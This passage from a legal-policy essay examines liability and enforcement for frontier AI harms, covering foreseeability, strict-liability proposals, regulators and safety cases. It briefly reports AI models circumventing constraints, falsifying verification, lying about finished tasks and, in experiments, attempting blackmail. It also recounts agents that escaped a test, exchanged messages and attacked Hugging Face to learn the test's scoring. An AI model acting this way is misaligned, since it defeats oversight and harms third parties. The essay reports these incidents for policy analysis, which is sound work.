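| 1 in a million | $1 million | No |

The developer's accountants can estimate the cost of the delay fairly well. The loss is harder to estimate, but halving or doubling it would not change the answer at a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The lawyers would therefore argue mostly about the probability.

An expert might estimate P by multiplying several guesses. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that somebody who wants to start a pandemic tries to use the model before the repair, a 1 in 20 chance that its help gets him through the laboratory work, and a 1 in 10 chance that the virus then spreads as he hopes. P is then 1 in 10,000. If the laboratory work is harder, and the second chance is only 1 in 2,000, P is 1 in a million and the developer may launch.

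A court that gave these two totals equal weight would get an expected loss of $50.5 million, almost all of it from the higher estimate. That is slightly more than the cost of the delay. A developer therefore can't defend itself just by showing that the risk is probably negligible, because a fair chance that the pessimists are right may be enough to justify the precaution.

The probability of harm, P, also affects how much care is reasonable. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing between three safety programmes. They cost $10 million, $50 million and $200 million, and leave a 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent and 0.1 per cent chance, respectively, of a $200 billion catastrophe. Moving from the second programme to the third costs an extra $150 million and reduces the expected loss by $800 million, so reasonable care requires the third. If all the probabilities were ten times lower,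 the same move would reduce the expected loss by only $80 million, and a reasonable firm would choose the second programme.

After an attack, jurors may find it hard to believe that the chance was ever as low as one in a million. Before any attack, a regulator that wants to delay a launch has no disaster to point to, and people may doubt that the risk is real.

### What platforms and developers know

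Firms with many young users can count injuries. If a chatbot has ten million teenage users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each year, that is about 100 users a year, and the firm can check whether a new safeguard reduces that number. A frontier developer can learn much less from a clean record. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 100, the developer would have about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one.

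Lawyers for injured children can also use what firms learned privately. CHILD USA reports that claimants and state attorneys general are seeking chatbot companies' internal test data, risk assessments and results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It cites a test in which Snapchat's My AI told a 15-year-old how to hide drug and alcohol use. It also cites clinicians' observation that some companion chatbots first refer users to crisis services and later validate their despair.

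CHILD USA concludes that such incidents establish foreseeability "as a matter of law". That goes too far, because juries usually decide foreseeability. But a company that offers a companion chatbot to teenagers would now struggle to persuade a jury that it had never thought of self-harm.

The evidence about catastrophic risk consists mostly of tests and warnings. Developers test whether their models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents released with a new model. Ramakrishnan notes that in 2023 several companies promised the White House to test whether their systems made weapons easier to develop. Even a competitor that made no promise would struggle to call such misuse unforeseeable, because foreseeability depends on what a reasonable developer would have anticipated, and a reasonable developer would have read what other developers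 publish.

There is also evidence of models misbehaving without a human attacker. Ramakrishnan quotes a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which companies described models that circumvented constraints, falsified verification and lied to users about finishing tasks. In artificial experiments, models have gone as far as blackmail and attempted murder, but researchers disagree about what those experiments show.

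Tests and warnings are good evidence that a kind of harm is foreseeable, but much weaker evidence of how likely it is. A biology test may show that a model helps amateurs with laboratory problems, which bears on the 1 in 20 in the calculation above, but it doesn't measure how many people want to start a pandemic. An executive who warns that AI might kill millions has identified a kind of harm without giving a usable estimate of its likelihood.

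A legislature can settle which kinds of harm count by listing them, as SB 1047 did with mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Courts would still have to decide how likely a listed harm must be before a developer has to spend money preventing it.

### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to METR, the attack's main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

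The breach was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it makes it very hard for any developer that runs similar tests to claim it couldn't foresee agents getting out and attacking somebody else's computers. Suppose another company's agents got out next year and locked a hospital's records, and a patient died because his doctor couldn't see his chart. The company could say that nobody had died at Hugging Face and that its agents had followed a different route. Neither point would help much, since hospitals depend on their computers and a harm can be foreseeable even if the exact course of events isn't.

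The breach is much weaker evidence that harm from an engineered virus is foreseeable. A court might accept it as evidence that developers can lose control of their agents, but not as evidence that somebody is likely to complete the laboratory work.

An incident like this also improves the estimate of P, at least for part of the chain. Before July, a developer could only guess how often isolation fails, but it can now ask how many comparable tests the industry has run and how many ended in a break-out. If one test in 5,000 had, a company that planned 1,000 such tests a year would have roughly an 18 per cent annual chance of at least one break-out. Most break-outs would do little damage, but better isolation would no longer look like a precaution against a fanciful risk.

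The claimants in the September 11 case relied on incidents of this sort, citing arson at the World Trade Center in 1975, an airliner's near miss with the towers in 1981 and the bombing in 1993. None of these closely resembled what happened in 2001, but Hellerstein let the claim continue. He was right not to insist on a closer match, because requiring one would let every new kind of harm happen once before anyone had to guard against it.

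### Does looking for danger increase liability?

If foreseeability depends on what a developer knows, a developer might avoid investigating risks to limit its liability. Ramakrishnan thinks this is a serious problem. A company that investigates a risk can cite its diligence in court, but its records may also help claimants prove causation, or show that it knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods have the same incentive, but American regulators can require them to test their products or report hazards. Frontier developers face far less regulatory pressure of this kind, and even SB 53 largely lets them decide how thoroughly to investigate risks.

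Kierans and colleagues take the opposite view, that thorough records reduce a responsible developer's liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that good documentation of how an operator governs its risks can lower its exposure to liability and make insurance easier to get. They also describe how Japan's system of nuclear governance encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and serious safety problems persisted while operators followed the formal procedures.

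The two arguments are more compatible than they seem, because records help a firm that found a danger and dealt with it but hurt one that found a danger and launched anyway. A developer therefore has the most reason to avoid testing when it expects to find a danger it can't fix, or can fix only by giving up a profitable launch, and the public most needs the test in those same cases.

Negligence law partly answers this question, because it holds firms responsible for what they should have known as well as what they knew. If other developers test for biological misuse, a developer that doesn't is careless for that reason alone. SB 1047 would have made the rigour of a developer's investigations a factor in judging whether it had taken care. But the victim must also prove that the missing test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have held the model back or added a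 safeguard that worked, which is hard to do when nobody ran the test.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harmed someone and had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators, but he doubts that this would be enough. A duty to test that applies whether or not anyone is hurt would deal with the problem more directly, because skipping the test would itself be a breach. Section 6 of Britain's 1974 workplace safety Act already imposes such a duty on designers of equipment.

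### Strict liability as an alternative

Another response is to stop asking about foreseeability and care. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a model bill for legislatures to adopt. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the bill would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models cause any of the following, in a single event or over 12 months:

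- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion of property damage

The bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted unexpectedly. Smaller harms would remain under existing law.

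The Future of Life Institute argues that negligence is the wrong standard, mainly because frontier development, like blasting, remains very risky even with safeguards, and because victims can't prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence about a model's design, training and safety.

Under strict liability, courts would also no longer have to decide P, the probability of harm. A developer that believed an attack had a one-in-a-million chance of happening could launch its model, but it would be risking its own money on that belief. This is attractive because the developer usually knows more about the model than any judge or juror.

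Foreseeability would still matter for a developer that publishes a model's weights. It would be liable for five years for catastrophic harm from other people's versions, but only if the harm was "reasonably foreseeable", so lawyers would return to the arguments about kind and course. Although the law was written with bioweapons in mind, its 12-month rule might also cover suicides. The summary suggests that if a court found that a popular chatbot had caused 100 separate suicides in a year, the chatbot's developer could be strictly liable for them.

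Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence, disputes the comparison with blasting. Courts have generally applied the blasting rule to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them, and the modern Restatement excludes activities in common use. A legislature can override both limits. He also objects that nobody can clearly define which capabilities are "abnormally dangerous", since finding flaws in software overlaps with attacking it. The Future of Life Institute's bill mostly avoids this problem because it defines liability mainly by the scale of the harm.

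His objection about incentives is harder to answer. A firm that can't pay for the whole catastrophe gains nothing under strict liability by making it smaller, whereas under negligence extra care might save it from paying at all. Strict liability could also make it riskier for developers to collect evidence. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps logs that could prove an attacker used it, but one that publishes the weights keeps none. Under negligence, but not under strict liability, a developer has to weigh the advantage of having no logs against the chance that a jury will call the publication careless.

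The strongest argument for strict liability is that some models may cause harm that nobody could have predicted or prevented. Weil argues that in such cases a court can't identify any precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model may itself have been careless. He cites a Pennsylvania court's ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also quotes Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton v. Stone* that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

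This answer works when the developer knew that a substantial risk remained, even if it could not predict what form the harm would take. It doesn't help the victims of a danger that careful testing would have missed and nobody had reason to suspect. They would receive nothing under negligence law, but the developer would have to pay them under the model bill.

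## Enforcing a duty of care before anyone is harmed

The fourth condition for borrowing a duty of care is that someone can enforce it before harm occurs, because the threat of damages adds no further incentive once the harm exceeds what the firm can pay.

### Why damages fail for a catastrophe

In the earlier example, reasonable care required a developer to spend $50 million on a two-week delay to repair its safeguards, because the repair would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $100 million. But if the developer is worth $100 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. If it cared only about money, it would launch without spending $50 million on the delay.

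Negligence law gives developers a slightly stronger incentive to take care than these figures suggest, because a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing even if an attack follows. Suppose the launch carries a 2 in 10,000 chance of an attack and the repair would halve it. A developer that delays the launch to make the repair also escapes liability for the remaining risk, so it saves an expected $20 million, still well short of $50 million. If victims had only an even chance of proving carelessness, the saving would drop back to $10 million.

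Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to cover the harm it might do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among several reasons firms take too little care, along with the hope of a government bailout. A more valuable developer would have more to lose, but much of a technology company's value is expected profits, which might vanish after a disaster.

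### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Claims over harm to children can also exceed what a company can pay. The owner of Character.AI, the chatbot service that Megan Garcia sued after her son's death, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It estimated its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026). Disney had agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the company's intellectual property, unless somebody bid more. The company planned to keep the service running while it looked for a buyer, and to close it if it found none.

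Character.ai's chief executive blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", so lawsuits were probably only part of the cause. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company and Google had agreed early in the year to settle several families' claims. Kentucky sued in January, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist.

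In an American bankruptcy, most private lawsuits stop, and injured people usually share whatever remains after secured lenders are paid. States can keep enforcing their laws, but they must collect any money alongside other creditors. Large penalties therefore mean less than they seem to. Adam's Law will allow up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, and at that rate a violation affecting 20,000 children would take all the assets of a company with $100 million.

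The families who settled had an advantage because Google, which could afford to pay, was also a defendant. Google had earlier hired Character.AI's founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026). A company can attract that much money and still have little left to pay later claims.

Children's injuries tend to come to light one at a time, so some families can collect damages before the defendant runs out of money. After an engineered pandemic, all the victims would be competing for the same assets at once.

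### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes that when an AI system causes harm that a court can compensate, and things could easily have gone much worse, the firm should also pay punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. Weil treats this as a near miss because a more capable system might have hidden its dishonesty until it could do far more damage.

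The proposal works only if near misses are common. Suppose 1,000 near misses occur for every $1 trillion catastrophe. A court can then charge $1 billion for each, which a large developer can pay. If only ten occur for every catastrophe, the court would have to charge $100 billion for each, and the first would bankrupt the firm in the example. Weil accepts this limit and says that if near misses are rare, lawmakers may need to consider requiring advance approval for models, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

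Courts would also have to estimate the risk. Suppose a court had to put a price on the Hugging Face breach, and one expert thought a break-out of that kind had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster, while another thought the chance was 1 in a million. The first estimate implies a charge of $10 billion and the second $1 million. A jury would currently have to choose between guesses, though Weil calls for research into better methods of assessment.

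Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that such damages might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that smaller harms linked to the catastrophic ones may be hard to find. A firm that had to pay might also struggle to tell which risk to reduce. Trout would rather have the government insure developers against losses that private insurers won't cover, and charge each developer according to its risk. A government can't compensate anyone for human extinction either, but the charge could still encourage developers to take precautions.

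Private insurers could also enforce care before an accident. They can inspect a developer, charge more for weak safeguards or refuse coverage. However, insurance gives a firm less reason to avoid losses, and an insurer has little reason to prevent damage above the policy's limit. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, therefore doesn't expect the market to solve the problem alone. He suggests requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, so that each has a reason to watch the others.

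In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout uses nuclear power as the model. Nuclear operators are strictly liable for accidents, but only up to a cap, which keeps the risk insurable. He argues that the cap limits liability less than it appears to, since a firm can't pay more than it has anyway. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing the disaster.

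### What officials would have to prove

A fine for taking an unreasonable risk avoids the problem of firms being unable to pay, because it only needs to match the expected loss. In the example that is $100 million, which a firm worth $100 billion can pay. Under Britain's workplace safety law, an employer can already commit a breach by exposing people to danger, even if no one is injured. But officials must detect the risk and prove the breach.

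The main laws and proposals differ widely in what officials must prove. They include the EU AI Act, a 2024 law with duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a draft bill that Anthropic has been circulating in Congress.

| Law or proposal | Who enforces it | What they must prove | What can follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Victims | Carelessness that caused their injury | Damages |
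| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom | Breach of a duty, such as the duty to assess risks | A fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue; a court can block the service |
| KOSA's duty of care | FTC | Unreasonable design, foreseeable harm and a feature that contributes to it | Injunctions and civil penalties |
| SB 1047, final text | California's attorney general | A violation and, for the main fines, actual harm or an imminent risk | A fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent; injunctions |
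| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of a duty, intentional or negligent, for a fine | A fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover; restriction or recall of the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk, for a suspension | Suspension of work on the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department, through a federal judge | A foreseeable and imminent risk above a set size | Suspension of the model |

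### Ofcom's first cases

Ofcom has fined firms without showing that they hurt anyone. In March 2026 it fined the message board 4chan £50,000 for failing to assess the risk that British users would encounter illegal material. Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* explains that firms must understand how harm could occur before they can prevent it. Ofcom also fined the company £450,000 for having no age checks and £20,000 for gaps in its terms of service, and threatened daily penalties if the failures continued.

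Firms must also answer Ofcom's questions on time. In May, Ofcom fined the pornography company Youngtek Solutions £500,000 for not having age checks and another £100,000 for replying late to a formal demand for information. A similar power over AI developers would be valuable because a regulator could ask for a model's test results before launch and treat a failure to reply as a breach in itself.

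Judging whether a risk assessment is good enough takes longer. The Straits Times' *British regulator fines suicide forum over $1.6 million, warns of UK block* (2026) describes a £950,000 fine on a forum linked to more than 130 deaths in Britain. Ofcom took 13 months to find the forum's risk assessment inadequate, even with illegal posts as evidence throughout. By October, Ofcom had finished gathering extensive evidence on how X assessed the risks from its Grok chatbot but had not said whether X had broken the law. The inquiry did produce one quick change to X's service, after it revealed that some accounts could see pornography without an age check.

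Ofcom has struggled to collect its fines. Griffiths (2026), its director for online safety, told a House of Lords committee in October that it had issued 31 fines against 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2 per cent of the total. Most of the smaller services Ofcom has pursued are overseas, and some have arranged their affairs to avoid enforcement. Griffiths thinks larger companies are more likely to pay, since they usually have British assets that a court can seize. It would be much easier to collect a fine from a frontier developer with offices in London than from a pornography site with an anonymous owner.

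Fines can change behaviour even when nobody pays them. Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures* reports later fines totalling £875,000 against four providers, all of which had by then blocked British users. Such a block protects British children as long as it holds. Blocking British users from an AI model would do much less to reduce catastrophic risk, since an attacker could use the model abroad to create a virus and release it anywhere.

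Ofcom can also ask a court to order internet providers to block a service, or payment firms to stop dealing with it. Under current law, Ofcom must generally show a continuing breach. Griffiths says that even an urgent interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. He suggests letting Ofcom seek an order when it has grounds to suspect a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious harm, and perhaps letting the regulator order temporary changes without going to court.

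### The FTC and California's attorney general

The FTC would be the main enforcer of KOSA's duty of care, the bill's central provision. In the version introduced in 2025, state attorneys general, 45 of whom endorsed the bill, could sue over its specific requirements, such as safeguards and reporting, but not over the duty of care.

The FTC can demand documents and seek an injunction. If a company knew or should have known that its conduct was unlawful, the FTC can also ask a court for penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. KOSA requires platforms to "prevent and mitigate" harm, so the FTC could plausibly act before anyone could identify an injured child. In practice, it would usually prove that a feature contributes to harm by pointing to children already affected by similar features, but a regulator worried about an engineered pandemic has no such group to study.

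SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general fine a developer only if its violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction without meeting that condition, so the bill as amended in August still offered a way to stop a careless developer before it caused harm.

The injunction would have mattered more than the fine for the developer in the earlier example, whose outside testers defeated its safeguards within a day. Because the developer spent $150 million on computing power, its first fine could have been at most $15 million, and a later one at most $45 million. Skipping the delay would have saved it $50 million, more than either fine.

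### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives regulators more room to act early. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (large-scale risk to public health, safety or society) if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. Developers of such models must test them, assess systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Unlike SB 53, the Act also requires them to reduce the risks they find.

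The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect in August 2026, and it can use them even if no one has been injured and no attack is imminent. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can ask the developer to add safeguards. It can also ask the developer to restrict or recall the model where necessary. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

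The same developer has $2 billion in annual revenue, so the maximum EU fine would be $60 million, slightly more than the cost of the delay. At Ofcom's rate of 10 per cent it would be $200 million, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million. But if the developer thinks it has only a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the expected EU fine falls to $30 million, and launching early is profitable again. Inspections and information demands therefore matter as much as the size of the fine.

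### Independent audits

Audits could improve the chance of detecting a breach. An auditor can examine private test records, question engineers and check whether a developer did what it promised. But as the disclosure laws show, an auditor who measures a developer against its own weak plan may find nothing wrong.

The House FRONTIER Act tries to address this by giving auditors a standard that the developer didn't write. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill and has long promoted independent verification, describes that standard as "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". The government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a discussion draft released in June would have required audits twice a year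 for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

If auditors compete and developers choose and pay them, an auditor who asks awkward questions may lose business to one who doesn't. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but evaluators' hope of being hired again could still influence the result. The threat of losing a licence helps only if the government can spot bad audits. An auditor could approve weak safeguards for years without a disaster, so the government would have to repeat some tests itself.

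The FRONTIER Act has not become law. Its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, hopes for a committee hearing in November and a possible vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Like KOSA, the bill will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it. Senators have separately discussed a duty of care that the Commerce Secretary would oversee.

### Who can suspend a model

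The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary decide whether to suspend a model, while Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would bar any other federal agency or officer from suspending one.

The draft also limits suspension to models that pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster in which over 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or the damage exceeds $1 billion. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker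 than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting the government's power over its products. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export controls forced the company to halt access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, and that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30. Requiring officials to present evidence to a judge would protect a developer that had merely fallen out of favour.

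Ofcom's experience suggests that relying on a court from the start could be too slow. A developer can launch a model in a day, and if it publishes the weights, a later court order can't retrieve the copies. The law could instead let the Commerce Secretary suspend a release for, say, two weeks, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The developer would get a hearing, and the public would have some protection while the judge considered the evidence.

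A faster procedure would not solve the problem with the word "imminent", which limits suspension under both proposals. In the earlier example of the model that helped biology graduates with the problems involved in making a dangerous virus, the safeguards don't work, but officials know of no one who plans to use the model in an attack. The developer can truthfully say that no attack is imminent. If somebody later starts to plan one in secret, officials probably won't know.

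Even Fathom wants Congress to change this part of the FRONTIER Act so that the government can push companies to fix gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. A better test for suspension would be whether the remaining risk is unreasonable and delay could make it impossible to control. An official could then object to publishing the weights of the biology model without identifying an attacker.

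### Safety cases

To apply that test, a regulator needs a way to examine a risk that has not yet hurt anyone. Engineers in other dangerous industries use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its installation is safe, and the regulator looks for weaknesses in that explanation.

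A safety case for the biology model might claim that releasing it through the company's own service creates no unreasonable risk of a mass-casualty attack. Three further claims could support this one:

1. The safeguards prevent users from getting dangerous help. The evidence would be two weeks of attempts by outside testers to defeat them.
2. The company can detect and close a dangerous account quickly. The evidence would be drills in which testers posed as attackers.
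3. Nobody can easily steal the weights. The evidence would be security tests and records of who has access.

If the testers get past the safeguards within a day, the first claim fails. The developer could still argue that it would catch an attacker in time, but this second claim also fails if its drills show that it takes a week to close an account. The regulator can then conclude that the release is careless without knowing the exact chance of an attack, and the developer can see what it needs to fix.

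A safety case would be useful in court too. SB 1047 would have required judges to consider how rigorously a developer had investigated and managed its risks, and a safety case written before launch is good evidence of that. A developer would find it harder to claim afterwards that it had thought carefully about a danger if its safety case never mentioned it.

A safety case can also give false comfort, because the people who write it usually want the project to go ahead. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed its safety case the year before. An official review found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake about a model that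 had run for a year without incident.

Regulators can reduce this danger by paying outsiders to look for flaws in the argument. For the biology model, an outside team might try new ways to get past the safeguards, or check whether the graduates in the original test were a fair substitute for a determined attacker. If the team had to publish a short summary of its strongest objections, the developer would also have to explain why it was releasing the model despite them.

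### Can a regulator judge care without an injury?

Regulators can already identify some kinds of carelessness before anyone is harmed. Ofcom didn't need a victim to establish that 4chan had no risk assessment or that Youngtek had answered late. An AI regulator could just as easily find that a developer had skipped a promised test, left its weights unprotected or ignored a failed safeguard.

It is harder to judge whether a developer that ran all the usual tests should have done more. Aviation regulators make this kind of judgment before a new aircraft carries passengers, but they have learned from decades of crashes which tests matter. For catastrophic AI risk, regulators would have to learn from smaller incidents, failed safeguards and deliberate attempts to break systems. This evidence shows fairly well whether a safeguard works, but less well how likely someone is to exploit a weakness.

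A regulator that cannot estimate this probability can still compare precautions. If a $2 million screening system would stop most of the attacks that succeeded in testing, and similar developers already use one, the regulator has good grounds to require it. The case for blocking a useful model is much weaker if the reason is that an unlikely attack might still succeed with every known safeguard in place. The regulator could be too strict or too lenient, and if it keeps a safe model off the market, there may never be any evidence of the mistake.

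## Whether reasonable care is too vague, and what vague duties make firms do

Critics of both KOSA and SB 1047 have argued that nobody could tell how much care would be enough. A firm that doesn't know what the law expects can keep its own safe product off the market, just as an overly strict regulator can.

The complaint combines three objections that need separate answers. The first is about fair notice, because American courts can strike down a law so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. The second is that a duty of care restricts speech protected by the First Amendment, which even a clear law can do. The third is the practical objection that firms may over-comply, giving up lawful and useful activity, whether or not the law is valid.

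Suppose a social network hosts a forum for teenagers recovering from eating disorders. The forum earns $50,000 a year, and the company's lawyers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that it leads to a lawsuit costing $100 million. The expected loss is $100,000, so a company that cared only about money would close the forum. If clearer rules reduced the chance to 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $10,000 and the company would keep the forum open. The teenagers might value the forum at millions of dollars, but the company doesn't count that value in either calculation.

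### The argument over KOSA

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) expects KOSA to have this effect. It fears platforms would delete whole forums because an official might later decide that a post such as "here's how I got through depression" had harmed a minor. It adds that compulsive usage, one of the bill's seven harms, has no accepted clinical definition, and that a small mental-health forum would be as exposed as Meta but much less able to defend itself. In a briefing on an earlier version of the bill, EFF (2024) warned that officials could also target news and political commentary they believed made children anxious.

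The current Senate bill addresses some of this. It requires diagnosable symptoms, so a regulator could not act merely because the news worried teenagers. Its exception for information about preventing or reducing the listed harms should also protect most posts about recovery. But a cautious platform might not trust its software to tell whether a post describes recovering from an eating disorder or encourages one.

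EFF's main constitutional argument is that KOSA regulates design as a proxy for content. EFF argues that legislators would not object to an app that offered children an endless scroll of maths problems, so their real target must be what children see when they scroll. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Revised Kids Online Safety Act is an Improvement* similarly argues that a design feature can be almost anything that increases minors' activity, and predicts that platforms will therefore censor whatever they think children would want to spend time on.

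The sponsors reply that the bill regulates products. In a press release quoted in Daily Citizen's *Child Safety Advocates Push Congress to Pass the Kids Online Safety Act*, they say KOSA would not remove any content from the internet or give officials power to sue "over content or speech". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that supports the bill, takes the same view in *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right* (2026).

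The bill provides less protection for speech than the press release describes. The text bars enforcement based on users' viewpoints, but a regulator can restrict speech about a topic without favouring any view of it. For example, the FTC might accuse a platform of recommending too many videos about eating disorders to 14-year-olds. The accusation would not depend on any viewpoint, but the easiest way for the platform to comply would be to stop recommending any videos on the subject, including those about recovery.

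The sponsors' speeches also make it harder to claim that content is irrelevant. Senator Marsha Blackburn said in *Blackburn Calls on Congress to Pass Senate Version of KOSA* (2025) that the duty would stop algorithms from promoting suicide and eating disorders to minors. Senator Richard Blumenthal has complained that companies drive "addictive, toxic content" at children.

The strength of EFF's argument depends on the harm. A case about autoplay keeping a girl awake at one in the morning can proceed without anyone asking what she watched. Even an endless scroll of maths problems could break the law if it kept enough children awake. It is much harder to explain why a recommendation system contributes to eating disorders without saying what it recommends.

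Senator Markey, who voted for KOSA in committee, shares the worry about misuse. He said after the vote that the bill could still be used against LGBTQ+ young people, according to Biometric Update. In a letter about the House's 2024 draft, the ACLU (2024) predicted that officials would claim that information about abortion or gender identity caused "serious emotional disturbance" or "serious bodily harm". The current Senate bill improves on that draft by including neither phrase among its harms.

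Age checks are another likely form of over-compliance. Both chambers' bills state that they don't require age verification, but the ACLU's *Oppose the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act)* (2026) argues that KOSA would strongly encourage it. The Congressional Research Service expects some operators to check ages and others to change their services for everyone. Either way, a law about children would also burden adults. The ACLU's 2024 letter estimates that 21 million adult Americans have no valid identification.

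### What the Ninth Circuit found vague

Courts haven't ruled on KOSA because it isn't law, but they have examined similar state laws. The most useful case concerns California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law meant to protect children's privacy, safety and well-being on services they are likely to use. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the Act took effect.

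In the latest decision, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (March 12, 2026), the Ninth Circuit kept in place a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending a full decision, against several of the Act's rules because they were probably too vague. One rule barred businesses from using a child's personal information in a way they knew, or had reason to know, was "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. Others allowed some uses of data only for a compelling reason in "the best interests of children". The court found a rule against dark patterns, interfaces that undermine users' choices, probably too vague for the same reasons as the first.

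A law is too vague if it doesn't give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to understand what it prohibits, or if it encourages arbitrary enforcement. Courts apply this test more strictly when speech is involved. California gave clear examples of material detriment, such as using a girl's data to connect her with someone who wants to abuse her. The judges were more concerned that the Act gave no guidance on loss of sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. The rules also referred to "a child", so a business with millions of young users might be liable because one of them reacted badly.

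The state argued that family courts have long applied the "best interests" test. The Ninth Circuit replied that a family judge hears evidence about one particular child, whereas a business would have to decide in advance what was best for all children. The words "reason to know" didn't make the duty any clearer, because a business can't know whether it is causing a harm that nobody has defined.

KOSA should do better under this reasoning. Its closed list of harms excludes hurt feelings and ordinary distraction, and lost sleep counts only as part of a pattern of compulsive use that significantly affects a child's life. The bill also refers to harms to minors in general, not to any single child. "Compulsive usage" is probably its weakest term, but the bill defines it.

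The phrase "reasonable care" is unlikely to make a law unconstitutional by itself. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld a criminal antitrust law under which guilt depended on questions of degree. Justice Holmes observed that a person's fate under the law often depends on judging such questions the same way a jury later will. No case defines reasonable care in the design of social media, as EFF points out, but the same was once true of cars. Carmakers also have to decide in advance what is safe enough for millions of strangers.

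The ruling is a greater danger to other states' design codes. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling On California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, those codes also use the terms that the court found vague.

### Duties that restrict speech

An earlier decision in the same case is more relevant to duties of care. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked the Act's requirement that businesses assess and reduce risks to children, including the risk of exposure to harmful material. The court held that the requirement regulated speech, because businesses had to consider content or proxies for content, among other factors. It rejected the state's argument that the requirement concerned only how businesses managed data. That part of the Act remains blocked.

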